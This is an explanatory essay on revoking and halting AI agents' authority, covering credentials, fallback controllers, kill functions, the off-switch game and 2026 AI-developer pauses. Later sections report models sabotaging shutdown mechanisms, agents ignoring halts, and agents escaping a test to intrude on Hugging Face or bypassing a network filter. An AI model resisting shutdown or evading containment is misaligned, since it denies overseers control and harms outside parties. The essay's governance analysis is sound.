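If an hour is too long to wait, the company can revoke the credential by telling everyone who accepts it to refuse it. But the message may arrive late, or not at all. An agent that places 50 orders an hour could place up to 50 more with suppliers who haven't received the message before the credential expires. A five-minute credential would reduce that to about four, but the agent would have to renew it 12 times an hour. A ten-minute failure of the renewal service would then stop every purchasing agent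 in the company, including those that work properly.

Delegation makes authority harder to withdraw, because an AI agent can create other agents and give them part of its work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each AI agent under an identified person or organisation, attach contracts that define the agent's authority, and check each action against those contracts before the agent carries it out. An agent could delegate only if its contracts allowed it, and no credential it issued could grant more authority than its own. An agent with a $50,000 limit could still create ten others with the same limit, which together could spend $500,000, so AULA also provides for a ceiling on the whole group.

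Revoking an agent's credential in AULA would invalidate every credential derived from it, even if the agents holding them did not cooperate. A copy that an agent made outside the rules would have no derived credential, so participating businesses would refuse to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the copy could keep running and deal with businesses outside the system.

Revoking an agent's authority shouldn't always revoke the authority of everything below it. Employees normally keep their jobs when the manager who hired them leaves. In the database language SQL, administrators revoking a privilege that its holder has passed on to others must either revoke the others' privileges too or have the database refuse the revocation until someone has dealt with those privileges. A company that revokes the authority of an agent that has delegated 200 tasks may want to stop 199 of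 them and find a new supervisor for the one that is halfway through the payroll.

Revocation also creates a problem when a supplier doesn't know about it. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879. A man had presented his wife to a trader as having authority to buy for him, and then became insane. This ended her actual authority, but the trader didn't know and kept supplying her. The court held the man liable. AULA would send each revocation to the other parties' software, which would refuse the agent's orders. The contract between the companies could also provide that a recorded revocation counts as notice. Whether it would count as notice to anyone outside the contract depends on legislation. AULA would log when the authority legally ended and when the agent actually stopped, so a court could see how long the gap was.

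Contracts often give a party time to fix a breach before it loses its rights, and AULA would enforce such periods. Two weeks may be reasonable between companies, but an AI agent can place thousands of orders in that time, so the contract would have to narrow the agent's authority at once and delay only the final revocation. AULA allows narrowing, but no published results show how well these mechanisms work. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations that compare the harm done by agents with and without AULA. They describe their statements that AULA would prevent particular failures as design claims that still need a formal specification.

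### Handing control to a simpler controller

A supplier can wait while a company replaces its purchasing agent, but a moving car needs a controller at every moment. In the *Simplex* design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller does the work as long as it can, while a simpler and better understood *fallback controller* stands by. A monitor selects which of them is in charge. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller relied on the older control methods of the 747.

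The monitor only has to check whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe if it took over now, and transfer control before that stops being true. This check doesn't require knowing how the complex controller works or whether its decisions are good. Engineers can therefore use a complex controller that they can't fully verify, such as a neural network, provided they can verify the monitor and the fallback controller.

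For a car approaching an obstacle, the condition is simple. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the braking rate, the fallback controller needs a distance of:

d = vt + v² / 2b

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², this gives:

d = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The monitor has to transfer authority to the fallback controller before the distance to the obstacle falls below 50 metres. If it switches at 45 metres, the vehicle will still hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, even though the fallback controller brakes correctly.

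In practice the threshold has to be higher. A monitor that checks ten times a second may measure 51 metres at one check and 49 at the next, which is too little. It has to switch at 52 metres to have 50 left at the next check. If the complex controller might be accelerating at 3 m/s² when the monitor intervenes, acceleration during the half-second delay raises the requirement from 50 metres to about 57. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the requirement rises from 50 metres to 90. A monitor designed for a dry road will switch too late in the rain, even if its code contains no error.

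The monitor also needs a condition for returning control to the complex controller. If it does so as soon as the distance exceeds 52 metres, control may switch between the two controllers several times a second. Designers can avoid this by requiring the distance to stay above a higher threshold, such as 70 metres, for a few seconds before the complex controller resumes.

The same reasoning applies to purchasing. Suppose an AI agent searches the market for cheap parts, and the fallback is a fixed order with a reliable supplier that delivers in seven days. If switching takes a day, the company has to start switching while it still has at least eight days' worth of parts.

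### Handing control to a person

UN Regulation No. 157 governs cars that can keep to their lane without the driver's attention, so it has to provide for returning control to a driver who may be occupied with something else, such as reading email. When adopted in 2020, it covered speeds up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

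Under the procedure adopted in 2020, a system that reaches the limits of what it can handle issues a *transition demand*, a warning that the driver must take over. The system keeps driving and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. It waits at least ten seconds for the driver to respond, and if the driver doesn't, it starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally in its lane and braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre without waiting. Once the car has stopped, the driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the engine.

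If the system knows in advance that it will have to give up control, for example because the motorway ends, it has to warn the driver early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. This is the switching condition with a ten-second wait for the driver added. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 to stop, for a total of roughly 200 metres. At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 metres.

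The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and showing signs of being available, such as eye or head movements. These checks can detect an absent or sleeping driver, but they can't establish that the driver understands the situation. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. The pilots were qualified and at the controls, but their instruments disagreed. They stalled the aircraft without realising it, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Stopping is also an imperfect fallback, since a stationary car in a motorway lane endangers the cars behind it.

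A manager who takes over from a purchasing agent faces a milder form of the pilots' problem. A notice that says only "Agent suspended, please review" gives the manager authority without the knowledge needed to use it. The manager has to know which orders are open, what the agent has promised to whom, and which decision is due first. If the agent has been handling 300 suppliers, one manager may not be able to take over in time, however good the summary is, and the company would do better to transfer the work in parts.

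### When the evidence for an agent's authority runs out

A purchasing or trading agent has no braking distance from which a monitor could calculate when to intervene. Two proposals from 2026 tie its authority to evidence instead. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the present situation. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the test results are still accurate but no longer show that the agent can cope. The software then recalculates the agent's authority, which can shrink or grow but never exceed a ceiling the principal has set.

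Shajari tested this on a prototype built from open-source trading software, with a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 an order, and the agent could initially place real orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the recorded state of the market changed from "normal" to "novel", the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice trades for a person to approve. The agent regained its original authority when the market returned to normal. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. Under a more tolerant policy, with the same evidence and the same market change, the agent could still place real orders of up to $5,000. Evidence alone therefore doesn't determine how much authority an agent should have, because someone must also decide how much risk to accept.

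These tests show that the software follows its rules in the cases Shajari chose, but not that it can recognise a crisis, because the tests supplied the label "novel". They also didn't cover delegation, or authority that grows gradually as an agent proves itself.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of conditions that must all hold before an agent acts. If any condition fails, or if the software can't tell whether it holds, the agent has to retry, switch to another component, ask a person, wait or stop. For example, if an agent is preparing a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines, the contract makes it fetch a new list and then pass the order to a qualified clinician. If no clinician can respond before the deadline, the agent must wait or stop. The contract never treats a reviewer's silence as approval,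 so it doesn't transfer authority to someone who is absent.

A good result elsewhere cannot make up for a failed condition. Systems that add up risks work differently. In an example Zabolotnii found in a software vendor's documentation, the system quarantines a message if its total risk score reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's password scores only 0.38 if nothing else about it is suspicious, so it gets through.

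Zabolotnii compared the two approaches on 174 invented file changes by a programming agent, half of which contained a fault that the system should have blocked or sent for review. With the vendor's example settings, the added score let through 80 of the 87 faulty changes. The contract let through seven at first, and none after Zabolotnii improved its detectors using those same cases. With its best settings, however, the score made the same decisions as the contract. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any single alarm blocks an action, so the score works like a list of mandatory conditions.

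The detectors mattered more than the way of combining them, because an institution can't withdraw authority in response to a problem that nobody has detected. A language model that hadn't seen the contract's code wrote another 124 cases, and the contract let through 35 of the 79 faulty ones. Even among the 62 faults that its detectors were meant to cover, it missed 16, and the best version of the score missed the same ones.

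The transfer itself has been tested less thoroughly. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences of events and the correct response to each. The full contract got all 18 right, a version that accepted old approvals after the situation or the policy had changed got 13, and a version that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. Because the same person wrote the sequences and the answers, this mainly checks that the program matches its specification. In a later test with 72 attempted actions on simulated software projects, the contract's decisions always matched those of two language models acting as judges, but so did those of a separately written program that followed the same policy. None of the 72 attempts led to a situation where the agent should have waited because no reviewer was available.

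### Orders already on their way

An agent may lose its authority after placing an order but before the order takes effect. In Shajari's example, new evidence lowers an agent's limit while its trading order waits in a queue. Because the order has already been approved, the program that empties the queue still sends it to the broker.

Shajari's solution is to number each version of an agent's authority. If the order was approved under version 41 and the limit then changes, the current version becomes 42. Before the order reaches the broker, a final checkpoint compares the two numbers and rejects the order, which then needs a new approval. In the prototype, the checkpoint rejected an outdated order and the broker received nothing. The test presented the order directly to the checkpoint, without a queue, and didn't cover a change of authority between the check and the order's arrival at the broker.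 Preventing an outdated order from executing in that case might require the broker to compare the numbers at the moment it executes the trade, but an outside company may see little reason to build this for its customers' agents.

In the prototype, one version number covers everything an agent may do, so lowering a purchasing agent's limit for machine parts would also invalidate its pending orders for paper. But version numbers can also keep two agents from acting in the same role. Suppose a purchasing agent loses its connection, the company appoints a replacement under a new number, and the old agent then reconnects and resumes work. Any supplier that checks the number will refuse the old agent's orders. Engineers who build systems from many computers call this *fencing*.

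Stopping an action is sometimes worse than finishing it. If an agent has paid a $5,000 deposit on a machine and hired a truck to collect it, the company could lose the deposit, the truck booking and the machine by revoking the agent's authority before the final payment. In a similar case among people, the French Civil Code requires an agent whose principal has died to finish what they have begun if delay would be dangerous. A company could write a comparable rule into a revocation, with a list of actions to complete, cancel or pass to the successor. The list should come from the monitor's log, not from the agent's account of what it left unfinished.

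## Duties to halt

A list of actions to complete, cancel or pass to a successor helps only once someone has decided to stop the agent. The company can also stop an activity without withdrawing its agents' authority. For example, it can freeze all purchasing for an afternoon while it investigates a forged invoice, then let its agents resume with the same limits.

A demand that people "must be able to stop" an AI system can refer to three different duties. Someone may have to build and maintain a means of stopping the system. Someone may have to use it when a stated condition occurs or an authorised person gives the order. Or the system may contain its own instruction to stop. For the company's purchasing agents, the duties might look like this:

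| | To make the agents stoppable | To stop them | The agents' programmed stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The developer and the IT department | The head of purchasing | The software that runs the agents |
| Trigger | None, since the duty applies before anything goes wrong | Suspected fraud, or an order from the finance director | A measured condition, such as 50 orders in an hour |
| Scope | Every route by which an agent can buy | All purchasing, or one supplier | The actions that pass through the software |
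| Who may order the halt | Nobody has to | The head of purchasing or the finance director | Nobody has to |
| Who may order resumption | Not applicable | The finance director, after an investigation | A person who has checked the cause |

Fulfilling one of these duties doesn't fulfil the others. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. A marked stop button was beside him, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

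Even trained people with a clear duty to stop often don't. Airlines require pilots to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. According to a 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation that Perez cites, pilots break off only about 3% of unstable approaches.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital failed to stop one of its own programs for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

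Knight's program took customers' orders for shares, split them into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. In the days before the failure, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but not the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from buying once a customer's order was full. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server therefore kept trading on orders it had already filled.

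The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the average rate of trading, the account would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. For some strategies of one trading group, Knight did have software that automatically stopped trading when losses reached a limit.

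Knight's technicians tried to repair the program while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned, and that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. If the trades had come at a steady pace, disconnecting it after ten minutes would have prevented more than three quarters of them.

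The order doesn't explain why nobody disconnected the program sooner. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting the program would have left some customers' orders unfilled. An engineer who suspects a fault but can't yet identify it may reasonably hesitate. A written rule would have settled the question in advance. It could, for example, have required staff to disconnect the program if it sent out orders for more shares than customers had requested, but Knight didn't compare the two numbers.

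The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident cost, in the agency's first case under a 2010 rule on controlling the risks of market access. Knight had not installed a stop, even though the prospect of losing hundreds of millions gave it a much stronger reason to do so than any likely fine.

### Four legal models

Legal rules on stopping differ in how many of these questions they answer:

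| | Order to withdraw from a mine (US) | Trading "kill functionality" (EU) | Market-wide circuit breaker (US) | Stop function for high-risk AI (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The mine operator | The investment firm | The exchanges | The provider, who has to build it in |
| Trigger | An inspector finds an imminent danger | An emergency, not defined further | The S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% | Not stated |
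| Scope | The dangerous area | Any or all unexecuted orders | Trading in shares and options | The AI system |
| Who may order the halt | The inspector | The firm | Nobody has to | The person overseeing the system |
| Who may order resumption | An inspector, once the danger is gone | Not stated | Nobody has to, since the halt expires | Not stated |

The order to withdraw from a mine is the most complete order to halt, and other American workplaces don't have an equivalent. An ordinary workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the site. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to do so, and the court must let the workers needed for a "safe and orderly" stop remain. Perez points out that the person who sees a danger often lacks the authority to stop the work. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a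 shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. A company could similarly let any clerk who notices strange orders ask for a halt, and give somebody on every shift the power to grant it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel their unexecuted orders immediately on every trading venue they use. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, since it couldn't otherwise cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Its compliance staff must have access to the function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, explains that one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset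 of them, though the function doesn't have to be a single button.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own kill function, which cancels unexecuted orders. The function covers cases in which a member can't delete its own orders, the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or the market operator or a public authority has suspended trading. This provides a backup if a firm is as slow to halt as Knight was. But it doesn't undo trades, and Knight's losses came from 4 million trades that it had already executed.

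Circuit breakers stop trading without anyone deciding whether the fall in prices is justified. According to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, a fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Morris (2020) reported in *Wall Street circuit breakers* that the 7% halt began less than five minutes after trading opened on 9 March 2020. The market still closed 7.6% down, so the pause didn't reverse the fall, though it may have given traders time to think. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, describes a narrower version for single stocks. Trading in a stock pauses if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a permitted band around its average over the previous five minutes.

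The main text for AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state for each kind of system. Perez's main criticism is that the Act creates a means of stopping without rules on who may order a halt, on what evidence, and when the system may run again. This fits Article 14 better than the Act as a whole, because Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and national authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. But neither article specifies what evidence is enough to resume use.

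These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so a company that wants a stop function for it will have to require one by contract.

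Perez also examined 40 official and private documents on AI governance and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. He then had two language models from different developers classify 1,213 incidents in which AI systems caused harm. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible, people dealing with fraud or deepfakes usually had a technical means but no clear authority to use it, whereas with vehicles and robots the means was usually missing. Stops are probably more common than the 80% figure suggests, because a database of incidents is unlikely to include systems that somebody stopped before they did harm.

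### Programs that stop themselves

The simplest programmed stop is a *watchdog timer*, a counter that runs down to zero unless the program resets it at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the resets stop and the watchdog restarts the machine or switches it off. Trains use the same idea for drivers, who have to keep pressing a pedal or button to show they're awake. But a watchdog only detects when a program stops responding, and many dangerous programs keep responding. Knight's program would have kept resetting its timer while it made 1,500 trades a second. A company that relies on a watchdog for its purchasing agents also needs limits on what they do while they're responding normally.

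Another form is *blocking by default*, in which an action needs a positive signal to go ahead, so losing the signal stops it. Chemical plants commonly work this way. Sensors keep the shutdown valves open, and a power cut closes them. In 2017 this kind of protection exposed an attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers had planted software, later named Triton, to reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely. Perez notes that investigators discovered Triton only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

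Blocking by default treats a forbidden action and an unverifiable one alike. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, proposes to separate them by adding a third result, HALT. Before each action, the software works out which facts it needs to decide whether the agent has authority. It then returns one of these results:

- EXECUTE, if it can establish all the facts and they satisfy the rules
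- DENY, if it can establish all the facts and they break a rule
- HALT, if a fact is missing, too uncertain or inconsistent with the others

In Fernandez's example, a payment depends on the status of an account, the transaction limit and a risk indicator. The software accepts a fact only if its uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.2. If the payment is within the limit and the risk indicator has an uncertainty of 0.1, the payment goes ahead. If the payment exceeds the limit, the software denies it. If the risk indicator has an uncertainty of 0.35, the software halts, looks for better information and tries again.

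The distinction is useful because an agent should respond differently to each result. Suppose the company's approval database is down. A purchasing agent that receives "denied" for a $14,000 order may conclude that the manager refused and look for a cheaper machine. An agent that receives "halted" should wait or ask someone to check the database.

HALT is less new than Fernandez suggests. The specification of XACML, an established standard for access rules, includes the answer "Indeterminate" for requests the software can't evaluate, although he describes XACML as a system with two answers. The Faramesh software described earlier could also defer an action. Fernandez mainly adds a procedure for getting out of the halt. He proves that the system will eventually reach a decision if the missing facts become available and stay stable for long enough to check, and acknowledges that otherwise it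 may wait forever. The paper contains no experiments. He also criticises systems that act whenever a risk is "acceptable", although a threshold of 0.2 allows some risk too.

A halt can also apply to only part of a response. *HALO* (2026) splits an agent's output into components and records which depend on which. In its example, an agent flying a drone produces a notice to the operator, a sensor report, a flight command, and a confirmation that the command was sent. If the flight command lacks a prerequisite, the software holds back the command and the confirmation, but the operator still gets the notice and the sensor report. The method relies on the agent to declare the dependencies, which the software checks against trusted rules.

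### When in doubt, stop?

Fernandez writes that in safety-critical systems "halting is always preferable to acting without constructible authority", meaning authority that the software can establish from current facts. This is true only if the system is safe while halted.

Halting an agent partway through a trade can expose a company to losses. Suppose a trading agent buys 100,000 shares at $50.00 on one exchange, planning to sell them at once for $50.05 on another and gain $5,000. After the purchase, the risk database stops responding and the software halts the agent. The company now owns $5 million of shares it never meant to keep, and a 2% fall in their price would cost it $100,000. A kill function that cancelled every unexecuted order would also cancel the sale that would have removed this risk. This may be one reason why ESMA mentions gradual procedures and the option of withdrawing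 only some orders.

Under a better rule, this agent could only reduce its existing position when in doubt. This requires a correct record of the position. At Knight, one part of the system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but the program sending new orders didn't receive that information. The company running the agent could instead check its authority for the purchase and the sale together, before either takes place. That would avoid a halt between the two, but it would give up the fresh check that Fernandez wants before every action.

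Cars raise the same problem. Lenders in the United States have long fitted risky borrowers' cars with devices that can prevent the engine from starting. The devices normally don't shut off a running engine, so they don't strand cars in traffic. But disabling a parked car can also be dangerous. In 2014 *The New York Times* reported on a woman in Las Vegas whose van had been disabled because she was behind on her payments. It wouldn't start when she needed to take her daughter, who had asthma and a high fever, to hospital. A lender can reduce this danger by giving the borrower a code that allows the car to start in an emergency, much like the hospital override for patient records.

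Remote stops also need protection against unauthorized use. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, logged in through a colleague's account and disabled more than 100 customers' cars.

When many systems halt at once, they can cause harm that one halting alone would not. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but that some had sent its remote staff requests for confirmation, which arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Such a request was a sensible precaution for a single car. A company whose 300 purchasing agents all halt when one database fails could face a similar backlog of requests.

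A halt can also do damage when people expect it. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market after 7%. On its fourth day, the circuit breaker closed the market less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the scheme that evening. Critics thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

Because stopping a machine can be unsafe, engineers specify in advance how it should stop. The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes a stop that cuts the power at once from one that brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause an explosion or a leak, so trained operators follow a written shutdown sequence. An AI agent needs a similar sequence for the tasks and orders it leaves behind.

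### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell (2017) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

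Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore does better by leaving the human in control of the switch. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to defer, because the human has information that it lacks.

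People make mistakes, however. Let p be the probability that the action is good, and let e be the probability that the human decides wrongly, whether by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Then:

value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

value of deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

The two are equal when e = 1 − p. In the example, deferring loses its advantage once the human errs 40% of the time. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it does better by ignoring a human who errs more than 5% of the time. If it is certain, it gains nothing by deferring, even to a human who never errs.

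Overconfidence is therefore dangerous, but the model assumes that the robot's probabilities are sound. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot with a mistaken model of what people want can become confident enough to ignore an order to shut down. People most need the switch to work when the robot is mistaken in this way. A program built to maximise its own score regardless of what people want has no incentive to defer at all.

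The model also assumes that consulting the human takes no time and loses no value. If waiting for an answer reduces the payoff by 4, deferring is worth 2, no more than acting, and in the trade above a delay of a few minutes could lose much more than that. Human errors may also depend on the robot, since an approver may rely on the robot's summary.

In the game, the robot obeys because it expects a better result, so it has a reason to disobey whenever it expects a worse one. An obligation to stop is supposed to hold even then. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, whose work Perez summarises, prove that a designer can't express such an obligation as an ordinary penalty, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer has to rank the stop command above every other goal. An agent designed this way would need to be very sure who was giving the command.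 Perez cites a case in which an AI agent deleted its files and handed over its administrator's rights on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Language models don't reliably prioritise stop commands. Perez reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even though their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when this instruction was in the developer's standing instructions instead of the user's message. The models were from 2025, and the tasks were designed to provoke the behaviour. In a test with more ordinary scenarios, the rate was about 16%. An agent may also acknowledge a halt and carry on, so *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop? (2026)* separately measures whether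 an agent mentions the halt and whether it issues no further commands.

A company can stop a model's actions without the model's cooperation, because other software carries out the actions that the model proposes. Perez points out that closing an account or cutting a connection stops that software whatever the model writes, provided the company controls every route through which the model can act.

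### The AI developers' pauses of 2026

AI companies had to decide several times in 2026 whether to stop their own work. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

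The best argument for the change is that a less careful competitor may overtake a company that pauses alone. But the new condition releases Anthropic from pausing when competition is closest, which may be when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. Market circuit breakers stop every trader at the same moment, so obeying puts no one at a disadvantage. No comparable mechanism stops all AI developers together. The change also shows that the old pledge did little to bind Anthropic, since the company could rewrite it.

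In June, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because someone had demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that the government should act through a fair and transparent statutory process. After training a filter that blocked the bypass, Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The directive remains unpublished, and Perez notes that the government hasn't stated its legal basis. In the same period, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under voluntary agreements.

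The developers chose the later pauses themselves, after their own agents had misbehaved. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

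In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then announced a pause on all other training and testing of its most capable models, and on any use of them with software tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop expensive work without an order, but not that it would do so before an incident or for as long as an outsider would think necessary.

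The developers also decide when to resume. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would restart training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. A mine operator, by contrast, has to convince an inspector that the danger is gone. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit outside evaluators, who could examine the evidence for a decision to resume. Perez objects that the proposals for slowing AI development leave open who may stop a system that is already running.

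## Who answers for the enforcer

An AI developer that decides when to resume its own training is enforcing a rule against itself, and so is a company that writes, runs and amends the software that checks its own purchasing agents. This may seem harmless if the software is good enough, because it blocks a forbidden order or cuts off the agent's access a second after the order is placed, leaving a court nothing to do. The DAO's investors accepted terms based on a similar idea, under which the code took priority over any description of it.

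The argument that code can replace law in this way assumes that the code matches the rule, that the people who control the code follow rules themselves, and that nobody is left with a loss once the software has blocked or punished a violation.

### Whether the code matches the rule

*Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026) makes a strong case for technical enforcement. An AI agent could reroute a city's water or send a command to a satellite before anyone can react. A risk assessment or a log can show afterwards that a rule existed, but can't stop either action. Das therefore proposes a design much like that of the Faramesh software, in which a protected component must check each consequential action against machine-readable constraints and authorise it before it takes effect.

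Das doesn't claim this replaces law. The constraints must come from an authorised process outside the software, and the responsible authority still decides whether an AI system is high-risk, whether a practice is prohibited and whether human oversight is legally sufficient. For example, the software could refuse to reject a job applicant until a record of human review exists, but a regulator or court would decide whether that review provides the oversight the law requires. Das also wants to keep the existing paperwork, and considers the design disproportionate for low-stakes uses.

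The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit one, and this one expires on 9 March 2027 unless Das replaces it or the organisation takes it further. An individual draft is not a standard. A company can't claim to comply with the AI Act just because it follows the draft, as Das also says.

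When software enforces a legal rule, someone still has to check how the rule was turned into code. In *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) propose that the US Congress require all but the smallest technology companies to document this in "diff maps", named after a program that lists the differences between two files. Their example is an executive's instruction to "seek user consent to process precise geolocation information". A diff map would record who turned those words into code, what training they had, how they interpreted "consent" and "precise", and whether lawyers or engineers made the decision.

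Such choices can determine whether the company breaks the law. Virginia's privacy law treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 1,750 feet, while California's uses 1,850 feet. An app that locates people to within 1,800 feet would be collecting precise locations in California but not in Virginia. A programmer who had read only one of the laws might never notice the difference. With a diff map for the purchasing rule, a reader would see that the code checks one amount on one form, and could spot the split invoice problem before a buyer did.

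Diff maps would also have to cover behaviour that nobody wrote down. Cohen and colleagues mention a trading program that learns to maximise returns and ends up trading illegally ahead of customers' orders. No programmer mistranslated the rule into code. The company could document the goal it gave the program, but would have to test the program to find out what it had learned.

A company also writes its own map. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. A company is unlikely to document deliberate cheating like this. Cohen and colleagues would therefore make an incomplete or inaccurate map a violation in itself, so that a regulator could act without first proving the underlying offence. They acknowledge that accurate maps will often be complicated and expensive, and that some companies may treat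 them as a formality. Their proposal is preliminary, so there is no evidence yet of how well the maps would work.

### Guarding the guards

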